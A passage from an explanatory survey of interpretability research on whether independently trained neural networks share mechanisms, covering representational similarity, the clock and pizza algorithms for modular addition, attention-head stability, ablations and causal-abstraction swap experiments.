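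The measure of neuron organisation would also be hard to apply to keys. It depends on the neuron axes, so rotating the activations can change it. Those axes matter in the digit networks because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, but they are arbitrary in a plain attention head.

### Networks that agree after attention and diverge later

Two networks can have matching representations at one layer and still use them in different computations. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) trained small transformers to predict 20-step random walks on a grid. One type of walk had to return to its starting point, another had to finish at either of two points, and a third had to return while avoiding obstacles. In each case, the walker's position and the number of steps taken capture everything the past reveals about the future.

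Immediately after attention, the well-trained networks were very similar. CKA between networks trained on different types of walk was 0.95 to 0.97 (the maximum is 1), no lower than between networks trained on the same type. One-layer networks trained on the obstacle walk were less similar to the others, but their CKA was still at least 0.72. The MLP then made the networks less similar. CKA between the simple returning walk networks and the one-layer obstacle networks fell from 0.82 before the MLP to 0.43 after it.

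The networks in this study share a mechanism up to the end of the attention layer, but the evidence for this comes from inspecting that layer, not from CKA. The heads attend almost equally to all earlier moves. Each value vector contains separate codes for the move's direction and time, so averaging the values gives the walker's displacement divided by the number of steps, plus information about the time. The study checked this across the types of walk. The MLPs then turn the same coordinates into different predictions.

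The scores in each row are nearly equal, so attention is nearly uniform and the keys have almost no effect on the output. The close match after attention is therefore hardly any evidence about whether the keys match.

The study also trained 60 recurrent networks, which have no attention and read one move at a time. These networks predicted the walks as well as possible, and linear probes could recover the same coordinates from their hidden states. The coordinates explained 86% to 99% of the variation after attention in the transformers, but only part of the variation in the recurrent networks' hidden states. A recurrent network has to update its record of the position move by move and can't average all the earlier moves at once, so the two designs must take different steps even though they hold the same information and perform equally well.

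### Clocks and pizzas

The best-known dispute about whether attention networks share a mechanism concerns modular addition, which keeps only the remainder of a sum. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers to add numbers modulo 59. One network had ordinary attention, and another gave both numbers fixed, equal weights. Both networks solved the task and stored each number a as a point on several circles:

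E_a = (cos wa, sin wa), with w = 2πk/59

where k is a whole number that differs between circles. A linear probe could read these periodic features from either network. Zhong and colleagues argued that the networks nevertheless used them in different ways.

In the clock algorithm, the network multiplies the coordinates of the two points to add their angles, using identities such as cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb. It then gives each possible answer c the score cos w(a + b − c), which is highest for the correct answer. In the pizza algorithm, the network averages the two points:

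(E_a + E_b)/2 = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The midpoint lies on a line whose angle is half the sum. The MLP uses absolute values to double that angle, which gives a score of approximately |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos w(a + b − c).

The extra factor makes the pizza algorithm unreliable when two numbers lie on opposite sides of a circle. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 1 and 7 and the midpoint of 2 and 8 are both the centre, although the sums are 8 and 10. A network needs several circles to cover these cases.

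Zhong and colleagues measured how much the correct answer's score depended on the difference a − b. On a scale where 0 means it depends only on the difference, the network with fixed attention scored 0.17 and the network with ordinary attention scored 0.85. When they removed all but one circle from the embeddings, the fixed-attention network's accuracy dropped to zero at particular differences, while the ordinary-attention network's accuracy did not depend on the difference. For the fixed-attention network with one circle, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores and the clock formula about 75%.

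The fixed-attention network also had three extra circles that a probe on the embeddings would find, even though the network barely used them. Accuracy was 99.7% with only the three main circles and 16.7% with only the extra three. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the extra circles helped early in training but not later.

### One algorithm or two?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* argues that clocks and pizzas are versions of one algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem shows when remainders are enough to identify a number. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In the networks, each group of neurons with the same frequency similarly narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and the groups together single out one.

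Under this account, networks can share an algorithm at this level and still compute those features with very different circuits. The paper compares them to two programs that run the same search, one with a linked list and one with a queue. The MLP's role can also be studied at a finer level. Zhong and colleagues checked the MLP's output for every input to confirm that it doubles the angle, whereas *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) examines how it does so.

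In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) make a stronger claim: the clock algorithm does not occur naturally in practice. They describe the input to each neuron in the first MLP layer as

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ′)

If φ and φ′ are equal for every neuron in a group, the whole group depends only on the pizza algorithm's midpoint. The two phases were nearly equal in hundreds of trained networks, with either kind of attention. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also analysed the clock and pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues released. In both, two dimensions explained over 99% of the variation in the group of neurons they examined, and the points formed the same disc.

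This is strong evidence against the original description of the clock, in which attention adds the angles before the MLP begins. It is also more informative than a similarity score, because the formula specifies how each neuron responds. But networks that share a disc at the input to the MLP could still differ after it. Anyone who claims that the networks share one algorithm also has to explain why their scores depended so differently on a − b, and why removing circles had such different effects.

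Researchers haven't settled on one description of clocks and pizzas. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) cites the unified account but still presents them as evidence that a task can have several algorithmic solutions. Its own result corrects the opposite mistake, treating one algorithm as two. Networks trained on modular multiplication had seemed to use all frequencies, unlike networks trained on addition. The paper attributes this difference to the choice of basis. Replacing each number by its discrete logarithm turns multiplication into addition, and the apparent difference in algorithm disappears.

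If sharing a mechanism means that matching interventions have matching effects, then whether two networks share one depends on which interventions are included. Removing all but one circle has different effects on the two networks that Zhong and colleagues studied, but both may count as the same algorithm at a coarser level of description. Anyone claiming a shared mechanism therefore needs to specify the level of detail.

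### What near-perfect similarity guarantees

The best case for inferring function from similarity comes from Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*. They measure how much a representation Z helps a limited family V of predictors, such as all linear ones, to predict an answer Y:

I_V(Z → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | Z)

The first term is the lowest loss a predictor in V can achieve without Z, and the second is the lowest loss with Z. Two representations are functionally similar for a task if, given either one, the other adds no usable information about the answer. They are representationally similar if maps in V can reconstruct each from the other.

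Almudévar and Ortega prove that perfect representational similarity guarantees functional similarity on every task whose answer the input determines. If an exact map converts the second representation into the first, a predictor for the first also works on the second, as with probes. The proof requires the predictor family V to include the map followed by the predictor, a condition that linear maps meet. Functional similarity does not guarantee representational similarity, because two networks can keep the same information about the answer but discard different details of the input.

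They also tested the idea on 58 vision models, with 12,459 comparisons between layers. For each pair, they translated activations from one network and fed them into the other's output stage, a procedure called stitching. As R² approached 1, the probability of keeping more than 95% of the original accuracy also approached 1. High accuracy was also common where R² was low. The experiments did not include transformers. The guarantee may also help little when the fit is less exact, since the R² of translated keys did not predict how well language models performed with them.

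This result seems to conflict with that of Braun and colleagues, who found good linear fits between networks with different functions, but the two papers use "function" differently. Networks A and B in the earlier table have identical hidden layers, so Almudévar and Ortega count them as functionally similar because either could do the other's task with a new output layer. Braun and colleagues count them as different because A outputs x₁ and B outputs x₂. The guarantee concerns what a network's representation could support, which helps in deciding whether a probe or an output layer will transfer.

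Stitching also does not establish a shared mechanism. It tests whether the second network's later layers can work with the first network's activations, but not how the first network computed those activations or whether the first network's own later layers use them in the same way.

The two copying heads meet the strictest version of the standard. Their keys are identical, so every probe on the keys transfers without loss. Their outputs on ten-token passages are also identical, so every later layer will match if the rest of the two networks is the same. Yet swapping the previous-token parts of two keys would change where the first head attends and have no effect on the second.

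## Experiments that test for a shared mechanism

Researchers can test for a shared mechanism by comparing where heads attend, removing heads and comparing the drop in performance, or moving an internal state from one network into another and checking whether the output changes as predicted. Matching attention patterns show only that two heads attend to the same tokens on the inputs tested. Matching drops in performance show that both networks depend on those heads for the task. A successful transfer is stronger evidence, because it shows that the later steps of both networks use the state for the same purpose. On ten-token passages, the content-matching and fixed-distance heads have the same attention patterns, and removing either one stops its network from copying, so only a transfer can tell them apart.

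### Matching attention patterns

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, tested how well attention patterns recur when a model is retrained from a new seed. They trained 50 copies of each of 24 smaller models, which had two, four or eight layers with 8 or 16 heads per layer, came with or without MLPs, and used one of two optimisers. They also trained five copies of each of two versions of GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, for a total of 1,210 networks across 26 architectures.

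To score a head h, they ran its network and a retrained copy on 100 prompts, flattened every attention pattern A into one long vector, and computed

s(h, h′) = average over prompts of cos(A_h, A_h′)

for each head h′ in the same layer of the copy. The highest of these scores is the head's best match, and its stability is the average best match over all the copies.

In a model with eight layers of eight heads, average stability was 1.0 in the first layer, fell to about 0.70 in the fifth, and rose again towards the end. The gap between the most and least stable layers was wider in deeper models. In models with eight or twelve layers, the least stable layer was 40% to 80% of the way through. Letting heads match heads in other layers raised the scores slightly but did not change this pattern.

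Weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every training step, made heads more stable. Switching from Adam to AdamW, a version with a separate weight-decay step, clearly improved stability in the deeper models and all the models without MLPs, and barely changed how well they predicted text. Bali and colleagues suspect that growing weights cause instability. In all 18 architectures with at least four layers, layers with larger query matrices tended to be less stable, with correlations from −0.03 to −0.96. However, the size of a query matrix depends on the coordinates used to describe the head, so it can change while what the head does stays the same.

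They also removed each head in turn and measured how much worse the model predicted text. In later layers, removing an unstable head tended to hurt prediction more than removing its neighbours. If this holds, the heads that researchers most want to explain are the least likely to recur in another network. But the evidence is weak because the correlations were small and noisy, and in an eight-head model each one uses only eight data points.

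Bali and colleagues measured the stability of the residual stream with CKA and that of the heads with cosines between attention patterns. The stream seemed much more stable, but the two scores have different chance levels, so their difference doesn't measure how much more stable it is.

### How high unrelated heads can score

Bali and colleagues report no chance level for their head scores, and it is probably high. Attention weights are never negative, so the cosine between two patterns can't fall below zero. The first token can attend only to itself, so all heads have the same attention weights there. Taking the best of 8 or 16 candidates raises the score further.

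Suppose that one head spreads its attention evenly over all available tokens, while another puts all its weight on a single token at each position. For a prompt of n tokens, the cosine between their patterns is

√(Hₙ / n), with Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n

The cosine is 0.68 for 5 tokens, 0.42 for 20 and 0.30 for 50, regardless of which tokens the second head selects. Bali and colleagues found that stability dropped sharply as they lengthened their prompts from 5 to 50 words. The cosine's mathematical dependence on token count may explain at least part of that drop.

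Many heads also attend to the first token by default. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, classified about 20% of heads this way in a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, and at least 70% in Pythia-410M. Two such heads have almost the same attention pattern on most inputs, even if they do different things on the few inputs where they attend to other tokens.

Bali and colleagues found that heads in early and late layers resembled the other heads in their layer more than middle-layer heads did. A first-layer head may therefore closely match a head in another network simply because most heads in that layer look alike. This suggests that a better baseline would be the head's similarity to others in its own layer. A match score of 0.70 would be good evidence of a recurring head if the other heads in its layer scored 0.30 against it, but almost none if they scored 0.65. Some of the dip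 in the middle layers may reflect greater variety among their heads.

Comparing heads by their attention patterns is a stricter test when the inputs are changed. *Start Making Sense(s)* (Rivière and Trott, 2025) studied two heads in Pythia-14M that attended from an ambiguous noun to the adjective before it, such as from "lamb" to "marinated". When a phrase was inserted between the two words, as in "marinated sort of lamb", one head still attended to the adjective. The other attended mainly to "of", the word directly before "lamb", so its attention had depended on position.

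### Removing heads and comparing the damage

Ablation removes a component to test whether the network depends on it. Rivière and Trott set the query and key matrices of their two target heads to zero, which makes every attention score zero and spreads attention evenly. As a control, they did the same to two other heads in the same layer. They measured how well distances between the model's vectors for a word in two sentences predicted people's judgements of how related its meanings were. At the end of training, distances from the intact model explained 15% of the variance in those judgements. Over the course of training, ablating the target heads reduced the variance explained by about 3 percentage points more than ablating the control heads did.

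In Pythia-410M, which has 16 times as many heads, the difference was only 0.1 points on average and disappeared in the best layer. Rivière and Trott suggest that heads in the larger model overlap in function. So if ablation damages one network more than another, that doesn't prove the ablated heads have different functions.

Xu compared ablations across seeds. Six copies of a 51-million-parameter model learned from simple stories, some of which included a secret code and a later question asking for it. In each copy, Xu picked a few heads whose outputs became much more varied as the copy learned the task. The table shows accuracy on the code question for two of the copies, after 4,000 training steps for seed 42 and 2,000 for seed 271. Layers are numbered from 0.

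| Heads removed | Seed 42 | Seed 271 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.843 | 0.526 |
| Seed 42's heads (four in layer 0) | 0.151 | 0.251 |
| Seed 271's heads (four in layers 6 and 7) | 0.838 | 0.273 |
| Random heads in layers 6 and 7 | 0.844 | 0.518 |
| Four other heads in layer 0 | 0.847 | not reported |

Seed 271 depends on particular heads in its last two layers, whereas seed 42 keeps an accuracy of 0.826 with all 32 heads in those layers removed. This is good evidence that the two copies retrieve the code differently. McCann's component ablations also support this conclusion.

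Xu also concludes that both copies use the same four heads in layer 0. That is less convincing, because head numbers are arbitrary and seed 271 has no control with other layer-0 heads. Removing any four heads from that layer might do as much damage. (A figure caption in the same paper describes cross-seed ablations as having no effect, which the table contradicts.)

Even a well-controlled ablation shows only where a network does something important. To find out how the rest of the network uses a state, experimenters have to change that state in a specific way and predict the result.

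### One swap, step by step

Suppose networks A and B both complete "Aunt Sally met Uncle Bob. Aunt" with "Sally". Each has a plain attention head that seems to find the name by the token before it. A second prompt, "Uncle Sally met Aunt Bob. Aunt", should lead to "Bob". A swap from A to B could proceed as follows.

1. State the prediction. If B receives A's previous-token information from the second prompt while reading the first, its answer should change from "Sally" to "Bob".
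2. In each head, find the subspace of the keys that carries the previous token. Let the columns of Q_A and Q_B be perpendicular unit vectors that span the two subspaces, and let μ_A and μ_B be the average keys.
3. On other text, fit a map M from A's coordinates in its subspace to B's. Then freeze M.
4. Run A on the second prompt, record its keys at "Sally" and "Bob", and translate each one:

   z = M Q_Aᵀ(k_A − μ_A)

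5. Run B on the first prompt. At the same two positions, replace only the part of the key inside the subspace, and let B finish:

   k̃_B = k_B − Q_B Q_Bᵀ(k_B − μ_B) + Q_B z

6. Repeat this for many pairs of prompts and in the other direction, and record how often the answer changes as predicted. This share is the interchange-intervention accuracy.

If B's head attends by fixed distance, B's answer will stay "Sally". Other failures are harder to interpret, because M may be a poor translation, or other heads in B may still find "Sally" and outweigh the altered one. Swapping B's own keys between the two prompts helps because it doesn't require M and shows the best result a translation could achieve.

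A success also needs controls.

| Control | Result if the networks share the mechanism | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Translate A's keys from the first prompt | B still answers "Sally" | The insertion itself changes the answer |
| Replace a random subspace of equal size | B still answers "Sally" | Any change of this size would do |
| Alter random heads in the same layer | B still answers "Sally" | The whole layer is sensitive |
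| Fit M on mismatched texts | The swap fails | M produces the effect without a real correspondence |
| Use an untrained copy of A | The swap fails | M computes the answer itself |
| Use new names and sentences | The swap still works | M has memorised its examples |

### When the map does the work

Most swapping experiments involve only one network and test whether it follows a proposed algorithm. The theory behind them is causal abstraction. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, express its central condition as

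τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

L is the network, H is the algorithm, and i is an intervention on the network. The map τ translates the network's states into the algorithm's, and ω translates interventions. The condition holds when intervening on the network and translating the result gives the same answer as translating the intervention and running the algorithm with it.

It is difficult to decide which maps this test should permit. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if the test permits every map, any network can pass it for any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. Roughly, the network must solve the task, be large enough to hold the algorithm's variables, and lose little information between layers.

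If every input produces a different hidden state, an unrestricted map can recover the input from that state, as a deep map between caches can, and then run the algorithm itself. After the swap, the map's inverse can pick a hidden state that leads to the output the algorithm requires. The network then contributes little more than a way to tell the inputs apart.

Sutter and colleagues also showed the problem in practice using indirect object identification, in which a model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". With non-linear maps, language models with random weights reached an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100%. As training progressed, simpler maps were enough for a perfect score. The accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how complex the map was and how well the same kind of map does on an untrained network.

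Philosophers debated a version of this problem decades ago. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if a physical system performs a computation whenever some mapping links its states to the computation's states, then almost any system performs almost every computation. David Chalmers replied that the system's parts must also have the same causal relations as the parts of the computation. Geiger and colleagues regard Sutter and colleagues' theorem as a stronger triviality argument because it applies even to theories that require matching causal relations.

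Geiger and colleagues give an example of a strange but permitted translation. The task is to decide whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that both pairs contain matching objects or both contain differing ones. The natural algorithm compares the objects in each pair, then compares the two results. Another circuit compares only the first pair, has no part that compares the second, and separately computes the final answer from all four objects. But the first comparison and the final answer together determine the second comparison, so under an unrestricted map, this circuit counts as implementing the natural algorithm. The corresponding interventions are also peculiar, because some of them have to replace the function that a part computes, not just its value.

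Geiger and colleagues nevertheless accept unrestricted maps in a minimal definition of implementation, because an experimenter could still, at least in principle, use such a map to control the system. They argue that a good explanation should also predict what the system will do with new inputs or after further training, and a contrived map is unlikely to help with either. They want the permitted maps to depend on what the explanation is for.

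There is some evidence for restricting the maps to linear ones. When a neural network learned the pairs task, rotating its hidden layer was enough to reveal the natural algorithm, while grouping individual neurons was not. But Geiger and colleagues also cite small recurrent networks that store a symbol's position in the size of a vector, so linear maps can't separate the positions. The dilemma in Sutter and colleagues' title is that linear maps may miss a real mechanism, but unrestricted maps will find one everywhere.

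To test the claim that two heads do the same thing in different coordinates, an experimenter mapping keys needs only the symmetries of attention, which are the coordinate changes that leave attention unchanged. Networks that have different widths or divide the computation differently need broader maps. An untrained copy of the donor network is a practical check on these maps, because any type of map that succeeds with an untrained donor is too flexible.

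### Algorithmic cores

Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, uses linear methods and many of these controls to look for small subspaces that a task depends on. Let H hold a layer's activations on N inputs, with one row per input and the average subtracted. Let J hold the derivatives of the task's outputs with respect to those activations. The method decomposes their product,

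HJᵀ = UΣVᵀ

and keeps the r leading columns of U. The core is the subspace spanned by HᵀU_r. It favours directions along which the activations vary and to which the outputs respond. A direction that later layers ignore can enter only if it varies together with one that they use.

Two ablations then test the core, using the projection P onto it. The first replaces each activation h with Ph, which keeps only the core. The core is sufficient if the network still performs the task. The second replaces h with h − Ph, which removes the core. The core is necessary if performance then falls to about chance. The table shows the results, using AUROC for the language models.

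| Task | Networks | Size of the core | Core only | Core removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-state Markov chain | 3 with one layer | 3 of 64 dimensions | Accuracy 0.75, as before | 0.24 to 0.26 (chance is 0.25) |
| Addition modulo 53 | 3 with two layers | About 15 of 128 dimensions | Sufficient | About chance |
| Subject–verb agreement | 6 language models | 1 dimension | 0.92 to 1.00 | 0.10 to 0.24 |
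| Indirect object identification | The same 6 | 16 to 143 dimensions over two positions | Above 0.99 | 0.53 to 0.69 |

The Markov chain stays in its current state with probability 0.75 and otherwise moves to the next one. The three networks' cores were nearly perpendicular, as unrelated subspaces would be, but the canonical correlations between them were 0.999, 0.999 and 0.93 to 0.96, so they held almost the same information in different coordinates. The third correlation is the most informative because it was much lower in the controls. In a larger control with 12 seeds, random three-dimensional subspaces had correlations of 0.89, 0.65 and 0.16, and cores from untrained networks had correlations of 0.90, 0.79 and 0.45.

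Schiffman also fitted a matrix that predicts each core state from the one before, and its eigenvalues matched those of the chain. The chain's next state depends only on its current state, so any three-dimensional linear code for the four states would give the same eigenvalues. The match therefore confirms what the cores encode, but doesn't show that the networks compute it in the same way.

In modular addition, the matrix that turns the core state for one answer into the state for the next consisted of rotations in all three networks. The networks therefore shared a kind of operation, though the rotation frequencies differed. The result doesn't settle whether they use the clock or the pizza algorithm, because Schiffman fitted the matrix to the average state for each answer, and either algorithm could produce rotations there. With continued weight decay, the cores grew from about 15 dimensions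 to about 50 as the networks stored more and more redundant copies of the same computation.

Schiffman studied subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 Small, Medium and Large, Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma-2 9B and Qwen2.5 32B. In each model, a single direction separated singular from plural subjects, and reflecting the activations along it reversed the choice of verb. On the same prompts, positions along this direction correlated across model families at 0.62 to 0.94. The models evidently share a variable that controls the verb. But the direction lies in the late layers, and in GPT-2 Large and Gemma-2 it comes from the last one. Any model that chooses between "is" and "are" must separate the two by then, so the result is weak evidence about how the models find the subject and work out its number.

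Indirect object identification provides the best evidence about successive steps. A core at the final token alone could reverse the answer, but removing it barely reduced performance. Schiffman therefore added a second core at the repeated name ("John" in the example). Reversing either core changed the answer, and removing both brought performance close to chance. Removing random subspaces of the same size had almost no effect.

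Schiffman then used data without interventions to fit a matrix that predicts the final-token core from the repeated-name core. When Schiffman swapped the repeated-name core between two prompts, the matrix explained 61% to 87% of the change at the final token. A matrix carried over from another model through linear maps explained 60% of the change on average, compared with 77% for the model's own matrix and about 0% when the maps came from shuffled data.

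One network's matrix can thus predict how another responds to an intervention, which comes close to the definition of a shared mechanism. This is weaker evidence than a swap between networks would give, because no state from one model enters another. The carried matrix may also work simply because the linear maps translate both cores accurately, in which case carrying the matrix through them automatically gives something close to the target's own matrix. The two models could then still use different heads and layers to get from the repeated name to the final token.

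### Comparing interpretations without writing them down

All these experiments require someone to propose a variable or a task-relevant output to follow. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) try to establish whether two networks follow the same algorithm without first identifying it. They call a high-level description of a network's algorithm an interpretation. An interpretation's implementations are all the settings of a network's internal functions that it correctly describes under a chosen class of maps. Two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations.

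To allow for approximate equivalence, Sun and Toneva measure the Hausdorff distance between the two sets of implementations. This is the largest distance from any implementation in either set to its nearest neighbour in the other set. Two interpretations are ε-equivalent if this distance is less than ε.

Nobody can list every implementation, so the algorithm samples some by altering parts of a network that don't affect the task. It checks whether network 1 is closer to its own altered copy or to network 2, then does the same for network 2. Closeness is measured by how well linear maps relate the networks' activations. If the networks share an interpretation, each should be closer to its own altered copy only about half the time, and the score, called congruity, is near 1. If each network is always closer to its own copy, congruity is 0.

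Sun and Toneva first tested this on six hand-written programs that check whether a list contains each of the numbers 1 to 10 exactly once. They built 100 transformers for each program. Congruity was high between transformers with the same program. It averaged 0.43 among the four programs that sort the list, and was 0.01 between those four and the two that count. For indirect object identification, congruity averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two families. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families. But the families also differ in training data and architecture, which could make their activations less similar even if they used the same algorithm.

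Sun and Toneva also prove bounds that connect representational similarity to equivalence. Let d be the error that remains after fitting linear maps between the two networks' representations in both directions. The distance ε between their interpretations then satisfies

(d − δ₁ − δ₂ − Δ) / (L + 1) ≤ ε ≤ κ₁ + κ₂ + 2ω + d + δ₁ + δ₂ + Δ

Δ limits how much the networks' outputs differ. Each δ measures how far a network's layers are from being linearly related to its outputs, and ω is the error in recovering the relevant parts of a circuit from its representations. L limits how much a small change in the circuit can change the representation. Each κ is the largest distance between two implementations of the same interpretation.

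Under the lower bound, a large representational difference rules out equivalence unless the δ terms or Δ can account for it. A network that stores a lot of information irrelevant to its output has a large δ, so the bound allows it to differ greatly from a network that has the same interpretation but discards this information.

The upper bound is less useful for proving that two networks share a mechanism. Suppose that d is 0.1, the δ terms and Δ add up to 0.05, L is 1, ω is 0 and each κ is 0.4. The distance between the interpretations could then be anywhere from 0.025 to 0.95, even though the representations are very similar. A more detailed interpretation has fewer implementations and a smaller κ, which tightens the bound. Permitting more maps loosens it, because more circuits then count as implementations of the same interpretation.
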